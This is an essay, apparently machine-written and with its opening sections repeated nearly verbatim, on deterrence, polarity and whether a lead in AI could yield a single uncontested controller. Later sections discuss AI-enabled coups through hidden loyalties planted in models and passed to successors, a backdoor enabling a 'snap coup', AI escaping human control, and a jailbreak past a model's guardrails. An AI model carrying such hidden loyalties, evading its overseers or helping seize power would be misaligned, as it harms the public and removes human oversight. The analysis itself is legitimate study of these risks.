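# One dominant AI power or several: deterrence, treaties and the balance of power

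## Balance of power, polarity and deterrence

The balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can impose its will on all the others, because they can resist singly or together. It is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics, and it helps to explain why governments keep agreements. No court or police force can compel a great power to honour a treaty. When one does, it is often partly because the other parties could respond to a breach with, for example, a trade embargo or rearmament. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that a state or company with a large enough lead in the technology could become immune to any such response. Their argument draws on the literatures on nuclear-armed states and on machine intelligence, which developed mostly separately and use some of the same words for different things.

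### Power, balance and parity

Power is the ability to prevail over others or to inflict losses on them. A state can have the second ability without the first. A small country may be unable to defeat a large neighbour but still able to inflict losses greater than the territory is worth. Monteiro's article on the world after the Cold War, *Unrest Assured*, sorts states partly by this ability to resist. It defines a "major power" as a state that could plausibly survive an all-out defensive war against any other, whether or not it could win a war abroad. Every nuclear-armed state meets this definition, including North Korea. Japan does not, even though its economy in 2006 was about $4.4 trillion, more than four times the size of Russia's, according to *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009).

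Ikenberry and his co-authors also distinguish power as resources from power as influence. A state can have more soldiers, money and laboratories than any other and still not get its way, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Napoleonic France had the strongest army on the European continent, but its fleet was too weak to defeat Britain's, so it could not force Britain to accept its terms, and a coalition of states eventually defeated it. Balance-of-power theorists expect this pattern to recur, with states arming themselves or allying against any state that grows too strong. Scholars call this response balancing. The idea still shapes policy arguments. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, sees a rough balance in both Europe and the Middle East, and expects China's neighbours to be the main counterweight to China in East Asia.

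Parity is a narrower idea than a balance of power. It means a rough equality in what each side could gain, or make the other lose, by fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it in the later Cold War, when each could have destroyed the other's cities whoever struck first. A balance of power does not need parity. If the strongest of three states has 50 units of military strength and the other two have 30 each, the two weaker states are stronger together than the strongest, and it cannot dictate to both as long as they would stand together. But coalitions can form late or fall apart, so a balance that depends on one is less secure than a balance in which each state can defend itself.

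### Counting the leading powers

Polarity is the number of leading powers, or "poles", in a system: one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or more (multipolar). Ikenberry and his co-authors take the usual definition of a pole from the theorist Kenneth Waltz. By this definition, a pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states can use and also excels in every component of strength, including population, territory, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. They report that scholars widely agree there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

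The American lead in that last period was very large. In 2006 the United States accounted for about 27 percent of the world's output and 46 percent of its military spending. Scholars disagree about whether China's rise has since ended unipolarity, and part of their disagreement is about measurement. Polarity is the number of great powers, and *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* reports that scholars agree on little beyond that.

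Poles need not be equally powerful. An analysis from the Cato Institute notes that scholars have counted Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its day. These cases don't fit well with a strict requirement that a pole excel in everything. In practice, scholars seem to ask whether a state is strong enough that others must take it into account in any question of war and peace. So in a bipolar world, one pole can be much stronger than the other.

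### Why unequal arsenals can still deter

Mutual deterrence is a condition in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could inflict unacceptable damage in return. Between nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an attack. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables all of the opponent's means of nuclear retaliation. Destroying most of them would not be enough, because even a few warheads on large cities would be a catastrophe for almost any government.

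A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose the attacker has a chance *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, and the fate of each is independent of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is then *pⁿ*. If the defender has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90 percent chance against each, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases, at least one launcher survives and can fire back.

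The size of the attacker's own arsenal affects this sum only through *p*, because aiming more warheads at each target may improve the odds. Past that point, another thousand warheads make the attacker no safer, because they don't reduce the damage a surviving launcher can do. The two arsenals therefore need not be equal for deterrence to hold. Each side needs enough weapons that would survive and get through, and how many is enough depends on what the other side could bear to lose. Britain and France have for decades relied on arsenals a small fraction of the size of Russia's.

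The same calculation shows where a small arsenal is vulnerable. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises from 12 to about 82 percent. The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent may also be wrong, because launchers that rely on the same form of concealment could all become visible at once. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, note that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding missile submarines as central to their deterrents. A general advance in undersea sensing would put all of those submarines at greater risk at the same time.

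Even without such an advance, specialists have disagreed about how safe the weaker side is. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press questioned whether Russia could still count on its ability to retaliate against the United States. Monteiro cites their work when he lists "a chance at a splendid nuclear first strike" among American advantages, but he still classes Russia as a state that can deter the United States. The two claims are compatible if no sane government would gamble on a mere chance of success. I think this is the sensible reading, though it means that deterrence depends on the odds of success and on governments' willingness to take risks, as well as on weapons.

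## Balance of power, polarity and deterrence

The balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can impose its will on all the others, because they can resist singly or together. It is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics, and it helps explain why governments keep agreements. No court or police force can compel a great power to honour a treaty. When a great power does honour one, it is often partly because the other parties could respond to a breach with measures it wants to avoid, such as a trade embargo or rearmament. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a state or company with a large enough lead in the technology could become immune to any such response. Their argument draws on two literatures, one on states and nuclear weapons and the other on machine intelligence, which developed mostly separately and use some of the same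 words to mean different things.

### Power, balance and parity

Power is the ability to prevail over others or to inflict losses on them. A small country with no hope of defeating a large neighbour may still be able to inflict losses greater than the territory is worth. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, an article on the world after the Cold War, classifies states partly by this ability to hold out. It defines a "major power" as a state that could plausibly survive an all-out defensive war against any other state, whether or not it could win a war abroad. Every nuclear-armed state meets this definition, including North Korea. Japan does not, although its economy in 2006 was about $4.4 trillion, more than four times the size of Russia's, according to *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009).

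Ikenberry and colleagues also distinguish power as resources from power as influence. A state can have the most resources, such as soldiers, money and laboratories, and still not get its way, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Napoleonic France had the strongest army on the European continent, but its fleet was no match for Britain's, so it could not force Britain to accept its terms, and a coalition of states eventually defeated it. Balance-of-power theorists expect this pattern to recur. When one state grows too strong, they argue, others arm themselves or ally against it. Scholars call this balancing. The idea still shapes policy arguments. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, sees a rough balance of power in both Europe and the Middle East, and looks mainly to other East Asian states to counterbalance China.

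Parity is a narrower idea than a balance of power. It is a rough equality in what each side could gain, or make the other lose, by fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it in the later Cold War, when each could have destroyed the other's cities no matter which struck first. A balance of power can exist without parity. Suppose the strongest of three states has 50 units of military strength and the other two have 30 each. Together the weaker two outweigh the strongest, so it cannot dictate to both as long as they would act together. But coalitions can form late or fall apart, so a balance that depends on one is less secure than a balance in which each state can defend itself.

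### Counting the leading powers

Polarity is the number of leading powers, or "poles", in a system: one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or more (multipolar). By the usual definition, which Ikenberry and colleagues take from the theorist Kenneth Waltz, a pole has an especially large share of the resources that states can use and also excels in every component of strength, from population and territory to economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. They report that scholars widely agree there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

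The American lead in that last period was very large. In 2006 the United States produced about 27 percent of the world's output and accounted for 46 percent of its military spending. Scholars disagree about whether China's rise has since ended unipolarity, and partly about how to measure it. Polarity is the number of great powers, and according to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* scholars agree on little beyond that.

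Poles need not be equally strong. A Cato Institute analysis points out that Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all count as poles in their time, although each was far weaker than the strongest state. These cases are hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that a pole excel in everything. In practice, scholars seem to count a state as a pole if it is strong enough that the others must take it into account in any question of war and peace. One pole in a bipolar world can therefore be much stronger than the other.

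### Why unequal arsenals can still deter

In mutual deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate with unacceptable damage. Between nuclear powers, this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an attack. To escape retaliation, an attacker needs a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables all of the opponent's means of nuclear retaliation. Destroying most of them is not enough, because even a few warheads on large cities would be a catastrophe for almost any government.

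A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. If an attacker has a chance *p* of destroying any one launcher, and the fate of each launcher is independent of the rest, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *pⁿ*. With 20 launchers and a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases, at least one launcher survives to fire back.

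The size of the attacker's arsenal affects this calculation only through *p*, because aiming more warheads at each target may improve the odds. Once it no longer does, another thousand warheads do not make the attacker safer, because they do not reduce the damage a surviving launcher can do. Deterrence can therefore hold even if the two arsenals are unequal. Each side needs enough weapons that would survive an attack and get through, and how many is enough depends on what the other side could bear to lose. Britain and France have for decades relied on arsenals a small fraction of the size of Russia's.

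The same calculation also shows where a small arsenal is vulnerable. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises from 12 to about 82 percent. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which may be wrong. Launchers that depend on the same form of concealment could all become visible at once. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, notes that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding missile submarines as central to their deterrents. A general advance in undersea sensing would put every submarine at greater risk at the same time, which is much worse for the defender than losing one boat to bad luck.

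Even without such an advance, specialists have disagreed about how safe the weaker side is. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press questioned whether stable deterrence between the United States and Russia still existed. Citing their work, Monteiro lists a chance at a "splendid" (fully disarming) first strike among American advantages, but he still classes Russia as a state that can deter the United States. These positions are compatible if a government would not risk an attack with only a chance of success. That seems the sensible reading, though it means deterrence depends on the odds of success and leaders' willingness to take risks, as well as on weapons.

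Deterrence also depends on belief, because leaders act on what they think a weapon can do, whatever it can really do. Karl Mueller stresses this in a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He also distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. Mutual nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment. Hiding a submarine protects the boat, but its main purpose is to preserve the threat of retaliation.

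### Two meanings of "unipolar"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes superintelligence as a term that can cover either a system that surpasses the brightest individuals in every field or one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A rival state's prospects of resisting would presumably be rather different in the two cases.

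In international relations, a unipolar world still contains states that can defy the leading power. Monteiro defines a unipolar system as one with many legally equal states, which distinguishes it from an empire, and a leading power that cannot control what all the others do abroad. If it ever could, he writes, the system would be hegemonic and his theory would no longer apply. The world after 1991 fits this definition. The United States had no military equal, yet North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 against American wishes. When Monteiro says that a unipolar system has no balance of power, he means that no other great power matches the leader. In the broader sense, a balance exists wherever nobody can impose their will on everybody. Much of that balance survived the Soviet collapse, because the other nuclear states could still make an attack on them ruinous.

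Writers on AI often use "unipolar" in a much stronger sense. In the forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single nation gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses to) and uses it to control the course of the future. In one of the post's scenarios, the leading country can make arbitrary demands of all the others, which no American president of the 1990s could do. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. By that definition, the world of 1995 was multipolar, even though it is the textbook case of unipolarity.

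The stronger meaning comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain. The concept is deliberately broad. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton differs from a unipolar power in the older sense in that nobody inside or outside it can challenge it.

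The terms "multipolar" and "singleton" are broad enough that the same future can fit both. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which the nuclear powers pool their AI work in one site and build one superintelligence that serves all of their governments. The post calls this "multipolar" because no nation dominates the others, but on Bostrom's definition it would probably be a singleton. The term "single controller" avoids some of the confusion. It means a state, company, small group or AI system that no combination of others can resist. The United States after 1991 was the leading power in a unipolar world but not a single controller, because others could still resist it. This difference is easy to miss when the American case is used as evidence about whether one leading power makes for more peace than several.

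### Who or what holds the power

A single controller might be a group of people who direct a very capable AI, or it might be the AI itself. Amadori and colleagues find that much expert disagreement is about which it would be. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic superiority, and they assume that its operators can control the system. Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about how powerful such systems will be, but they expect humanity to lose control of the system and either die out or become permanently powerless. Adherents of a third doctrine, the replacement doctrine, doubt that AI will let anyone prevail over everyone else. If they are right, the world will not become unipolar in the strong sense.

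Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) write in *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND paper, that AI could become "an actor, not just a factor" in world politics, with motives unlike those of any government or firm. Much writing on the subject doesn't separate this case from one in which people control the AI. For example, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a race to build the first self-improving AI, which then eclipses or cripples its slower rivals and leaves the world subject to its whim. In the essay's best case, the AI faithfully serves a reasonably selfless human or some idea of humanity's common interest, while in its worst cases the AI has goals of its own. A rival government would face an irresistible opponent either way. But a government that controls such an AI still has a population to protect and officials who can refuse orders, which gives others something to threaten or appeal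 to. An AI acting for itself might not have anything comparable.

No one knows how likely the distinction is to matter. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the odds at about 17 percent for one nation gaining lasting dominance, 25 percent for a lasting multipolar arrangement and 58 percent for a catastrophe in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered, chiefly by AI that escapes control. These figures come from multiplying a few personal estimates, so they are evidence of little beyond what one worried observer thinks. They do show why asking which country wins may be too narrow.

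Even when humans stay in charge, the country may be too large a unit of analysis. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of a "snap coup", in which whoever actually controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer planted, turns it against the state that paid for it. That state's treaty partners would then be dealing with people who never signed the treaty.

When two states agree to limit a weapon, and each can monitor the other and rearm if the other cheats, both have a reason to comply that does not depend on goodwill. If one state, or a company or AI system on its territory, then gains the means to block any response by the other, only that side can still enforce the terms. If both states foresaw this change, the weaker one had reason to doubt the agreement when it was signed. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is not credible because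 its maker will later gain by breaking it. What would keep the agreement in force once only one side could enforce it?

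## What restrains states, companies and a single controller

In 416 BC an Athenian fleet landed on the small island of Melos, and its envoys demanded that the islanders submit and pay tribute. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, wrote up the talks as a dialogue. When the Melians try to discuss whether the demand is fair, the envoys refuse. They answer that justice is a question only between parties with equal power to compel, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians would not submit. Athens besieged them until they surrendered, then killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

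The Melians had argued that Athens might still be punished for attacking them. They expected help from Sparta, which never came. They also warned that if Athens ever fell, others would make an example of it, and the Athenian envoys replied that they would take that risk. Eleven years later a Spartan fleet destroyed the Athenian navy. The historian Xenophon describes the Athenians lying awake on the night the news arrived, afraid of suffering what they had done to the Melians and others. Sparta spared the city, though some of its allies wanted it destroyed. Athens was vastly stronger than Melos but still had a rival that could punish it, and a single controller would have none.

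A party that weighs only gains and losses will break a promise when its gain, *G*, is greater than *pL*, where *L* is the loss others could impose in retaliation and *p* is the chance that they would. If a party would gain 10 from a breach and lose 40 from retaliation, it will keep its promise as long as the chance of retaliation is above one in four. The formula leaves out a lot, since governments and firms also act from habit, principle and concern for their reputation. But it includes the biggest difference between states, companies and a single controller, which is who can impose *L* on them.

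### States punish each other

No government stands above states, a condition scholars call anarchy, so states must punish each other themselves, with arms, allies and reprisals. Trade law shows how much this depends on a state's size. The World Trade Organization, whose tribunals rule on trade disputes, cannot fine a member that breaks the rules and can only permit the injured country to retaliate. In 2003, after the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs, the European Union prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs within weeks. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, also won a case against the United States, over online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators set its permitted retaliation at $21 million a year, and more than a decade later the United States had still not opened its market. The treaty and the defendant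 were the same in both cases, but the retaliation Antigua could threaten was about a hundred times smaller.

Allies can make up for some of this weakness if they are willing to share the burden of retaliating. No regulator can do it for them. A government can stop its own country's firms from competing by cutting safety, because it can impose the same rule on all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that this is much harder beyond a state's borders. The paper adds that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. That state would then have roughly the authority over other governments that a state now has over companies, but those governments would have no courts or elections through which to challenge it.

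### Companies answer to a state, and to others

The government of a country where a company operates can fine it, withdraw its licences, seize its assets or cut it off from its customers. A company also depends on employees who can quit. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had used their power to overrule the board, which was legally responsible for restraining the chief executive.

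The founders of that company had worried about personal power much earlier. Reason (2026) describes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk to reject a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". They were concerned about control inside the firm. The political scientist Ian Bremmer has made the best-known argument on a separate question, whether the firm itself could escape outside control.

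In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), Bremmer argued that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right, with a kind of sovereignty over the digital world they design and run. He pointed to their response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. Pavel and colleagues reached a similar view, arguing that governments cannot match the salaries AI companies pay and will keep trailing them in technical knowledge. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) is more cautious. It treats public and private power as entangled, since states seek control over AI systems but also depend on them to govern.

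If Bremmer is right, a leading AI company should be able to refuse its own government something important, or at least make the government face consequences for insisting. Three events of 2026 are relevant to this claim, all involving Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### Anthropic's three tests in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in a revised safety policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outside body could enforce the pledge, so *L* was small, whatever the harm to Anthropic's reputation. The pressure came from competition, which restrains a company's prices but here weakened a restraint on its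 conduct. A company loses much less by pausing if its competitors pause too, and Anthropic could not make them. The law article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* doubts more generally that corporate ethics withstand the pressure of quarterly earnings, and blames the design of institutions rather than bad faith.

In March, Anthropic and the Pentagon came into conflict after they tried to renegotiate a contract and could not agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military contracts. Anthropic sued, and the suit was still open at the end of June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. This gives the technopolar thesis some support, since a private firm turned down the world's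 most powerful military and stayed in business, although it relied for protection on a court, which is another branch of the same state.

The June dispute was more one-sided. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to send Anthropic a private letter. It required the company to get permission before any foreign national could use Mythos 5, its most capable model, or Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails for the public. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. An AI company may not be able to tell reliably which of its users are foreign, and a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now needed controls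 to check.

The government's stated reason was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that was said to give the model the abilities of Mythos, which can exploit software vulnerabilities at great speed. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner that reported the problem as Amazon. The report that prompted the government's action therefore came from a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power.

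Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos for a group of approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic pledged to deter and address security risks and agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration approved. It did so at the White House's request, without being ordered to, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default.

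The events of June showed that the US government had power over AI companies and could use it quickly. Although investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a letter of doubtful legal standing was enough to take its best products off the market for 18 days. Anthropic had some leverage, because a government that wants its companies to lead in AI cannot keep their products off the market for long. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the settlement as a step that would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". This leverage may explain why the dispute was short, but it did not prevent the government from acting.

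The order also cut off users in allied countries overnight, although they had no part in the dispute. The published accounts of the talks mention only the company and American officials. Bremmer's thesis seems to describe American AI companies' relations with the rest of the world better than their relations with Washington, though Washington was able to end the companies' power abroad too.

The Commerce Department's June order relied on a chokepoint, although Pavel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI lacks the chokepoints through which governments control nuclear materials. The order cut off every user because Mythos and Fable run on servers that the company controls, so only one firm had to comply. The same order would have achieved little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

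One company's experience over a few months cannot show how much power states will keep over AI companies. No model of 2026 could shield its maker from an order by the maker's own government, but a much more capable one might. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could give the state so much capacity for surveillance and control that it becomes despotic, or could strengthen private actors until the state loses its authority. The June episode is mild evidence for taking the first danger seriously, at least in the United States.

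### What is left when nobody outside can punish

Any restraint on a single controller has to come from within, perhaps from law, from offices that check one another, or from the people whose work the controller needs. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, cites Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. He credited Rome's stability to the ability of its consuls, senate and popular assemblies to block one another. On this account, a constitution protects people by deterring rulers from abusing power, even rulers with no virtue.

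Law and the division of power among offices depend in turn on people's cooperation. A court that declares an order illegal needs police to enforce the ruling, and a legislature that refuses to fund an army needs officials who will withhold the soldiers' pay. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, who formally commanded enormous forces, joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

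AI could remove the need for people who might refuse or expose illegal orders. Fisher applies this to ordinary institutions as well as armies. A company or ministry often avoids illegal acts because employees might refuse to carry them out, or might comply and then tell the public. If software does the work, there may be no employees to do either. Fisher argues that most soldiers would not fire on civilians, but that a commander with a fully automated force would not have to ask them.

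*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey the leader personally, even when that breaks the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models, which would behave normally in government offices and weapons until it was time to act on it. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, that loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons at a level nobody else could match.

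Automation could also make a coup less likely to fail because people refuse to take part. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one AI model replaced them, the chance could be close to 95 percent, because the copies would tend to make the same decision in the same situation. The true gap is smaller, because real officers watch each other and a coup can survive a few refusals. Missile launchers that share one form of concealment carry a similar risk, since a method that finds one could find them all.

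The same fact could work in the public's favour. If every copy refused to help, a coup that relied on them would fail everywhere at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train models to refuse help with coups, allow outside checks for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. Anthropic has done part of this. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, it instructs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic also writes the document and trains the model, and after the February change to its pause pledge, a promise that it can amend on its own looks like weak protection. A model that will not let its developers change how it responds to illegitimate power is also one that they cannot correct if they got its values wrong.

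How soon any of this could matter depends heavily on robots. Replacing analysts and clerks requires only software, but replacing soldiers would require machines that patrol streets, guard prisoners and repair one another. Armies still consist mainly of people, so the loss of this restraint would probably be gradual and visible, at least in the armed forces. That leaves some time to respond, although hidden loyalties in software would be much harder to see.

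Self-interest might restrain even a controller that needed no one's obedience. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies an old argument about bandits and kings to an AI that wants only to acquire. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition for them limits what each AI can take. On this argument, an AI with a monopoly would still hold back, because it profits from what people produce. Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them and 100(1 − *t*) when a ruler takes a share *t*. The ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at 25 when it takes half. If it takes everything, people stop producing and it collects nothing.

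This argument holds only if human output is worth having. If an automated economy produced 10,000 units, the 25 that people could add would be about 0.25% of the total, and the land and energy they use might be worth more to the controller than their taxes. The argument also doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a ruler who takes half this year will take more next year if that becomes profitable.

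### Constitutional limits on superintelligence

The political theorist Daniel Deudney was working on restraints of this kind long before the current AI companies existed. His book *Bounding Power* develops what he calls republican security theory, and Inoguchi (2008), in a review also titled *Bounding Power*, praised it as a masterly contribution to the revival of classical political thought. According to the theory, anarchy puts people at risk from neighbours whom nobody controls, while hierarchy puts them at risk from the ruler who controls everyone. Weapons that do more damage over greater distances make anarchy less tolerable, but handing all power to one authority only exchanges one danger for the other. Deudney instead proposes mutual restraint, in which the members bind one another so that nobody becomes the master. His main example is the early United States, whose founders wanted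 a union strong enough to prevent wars among the states but too divided for anyone to turn into a tyranny.

Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly*. They treat controlling superintelligent AI as a public safety problem that calls for republican constitutionalism. In this tradition, protection depends on whether those who hold power must obtain the consent of others before using it, and the good character of the holder or the machine is never enough. Applied to AI, that would mean dividing authority over the most capable systems so that no president, chief executive or laboratory could direct one alone.

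The approach's obvious weakness follows from their own description of a superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues quote: it "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rome's offices could check each other because each held something the others needed, such as money, soldiers or legal authority. A system that could do without all of these would have no practical reason to wait for a vote. The proposal is therefore far more convincing for AI that still depends on people.

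Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that frontier AI carries real security risks but fears that emergency measures will leave control of it to intelligence agencies or political appointees. He wants control divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties. The June order illustrates this risk. As Nonzero observed, it left the administration with access to Mythos while the public had neither Mythos nor Fable. The arrangement lasted only days and began with a claim about security, but it was a small instance of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. It arose through the same state power that kept a company in check.

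The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that a democracy that centralises its AI is competing on its rival's terms, because an authoritarian state will always be better at centralisation. Many people in Washington would object that a country racing China cannot risk dividing control, since committees are slow. The article's argument is a claim about political character more than a measured result, and a divided programme could still lose. Winning would not remove the problem either. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and Amadori and colleagues find it unclear whether a state that won the race could stay stable internally.

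All of these proposals need people who can enforce them when they take effect. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic in June because the company still needed servers, staff and customers within the US government's reach. A constitutional limit on a single controller would have to be in force while the controller still depended on others for things like these.

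## When a lead in AI would become control

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. That level rises over time. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from any present or future attack. North Korea, for example, can threaten to destroy a city without dominating anyone.

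### From a lead to control

A company has a lead when its best system is ahead of everyone else's, even if only by a few weeks. A state has preponderance when its resources far outweigh those of any single rival, as America's did after 1991. An advantage becomes decisive when all the rivals acting together could not stop its holder. The holder gains control if it then uses that advantage.

Much writing on AI races skips the steps between gaining a lead and gaining control. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She adds that control of new technologies is usually divided in this way.

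Control also depends on the leader choosing to use its advantage. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a government that could dominate everyone decides to give up its power and share influence equally among all people. The post also argues that such an advantage is unlikely to pass through several groups without one of them using it to entrench itself. That seems right, since a group that didn't entrench itself would be trusting the next one to show the same restraint.

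### AI that speeds up AI research

Writers who expect a single winner usually start with AI that does AI research. If AI systems took over most of that research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and the first project to reach that point might extend its lead over the others. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness* and thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive.

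Whether AI progress would keep accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*, but the next generation takes *d* times as much research as the last because the easier ideas have already been found. The time between generations then changes by a factor of *d*/*s*. If *s* is 2, *d* is 1.5 and the first generation takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If *d* is 3 instead, they take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. AI could therefore do nearly all the research without causing runaway progress. Both numbers are very uncertain and could change over time.

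Research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run. Amadori and colleagues report the usual answer that AI would ease these constraints too, for instance by designing more efficient chips. But somebody has to manufacture those chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

### Growth, weapons and cyber operations

A lead in AI could also become control through the economy, because an actor that could automate most work might outproduce everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, explains why a small group would find this hard. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and a 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Long before then, it would probably sell or lease its technology, because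 technology is more useful when it is more widely deployed. Christiano doesn't rule out such a jump but thinks it unlikely.

A large country starts from a much better position, though growth takes time even at extraordinary rates. If a country with 27 percent of world output, the American share in 2006, grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, its output would match the rest of the world's combined after a little over four years and reach 90 percent of the world total after nearly 14. The growth would require mines, power stations, factories and robots, most of which would be visible by satellite. Rivals would have time to copy the methods or respond with hostility.

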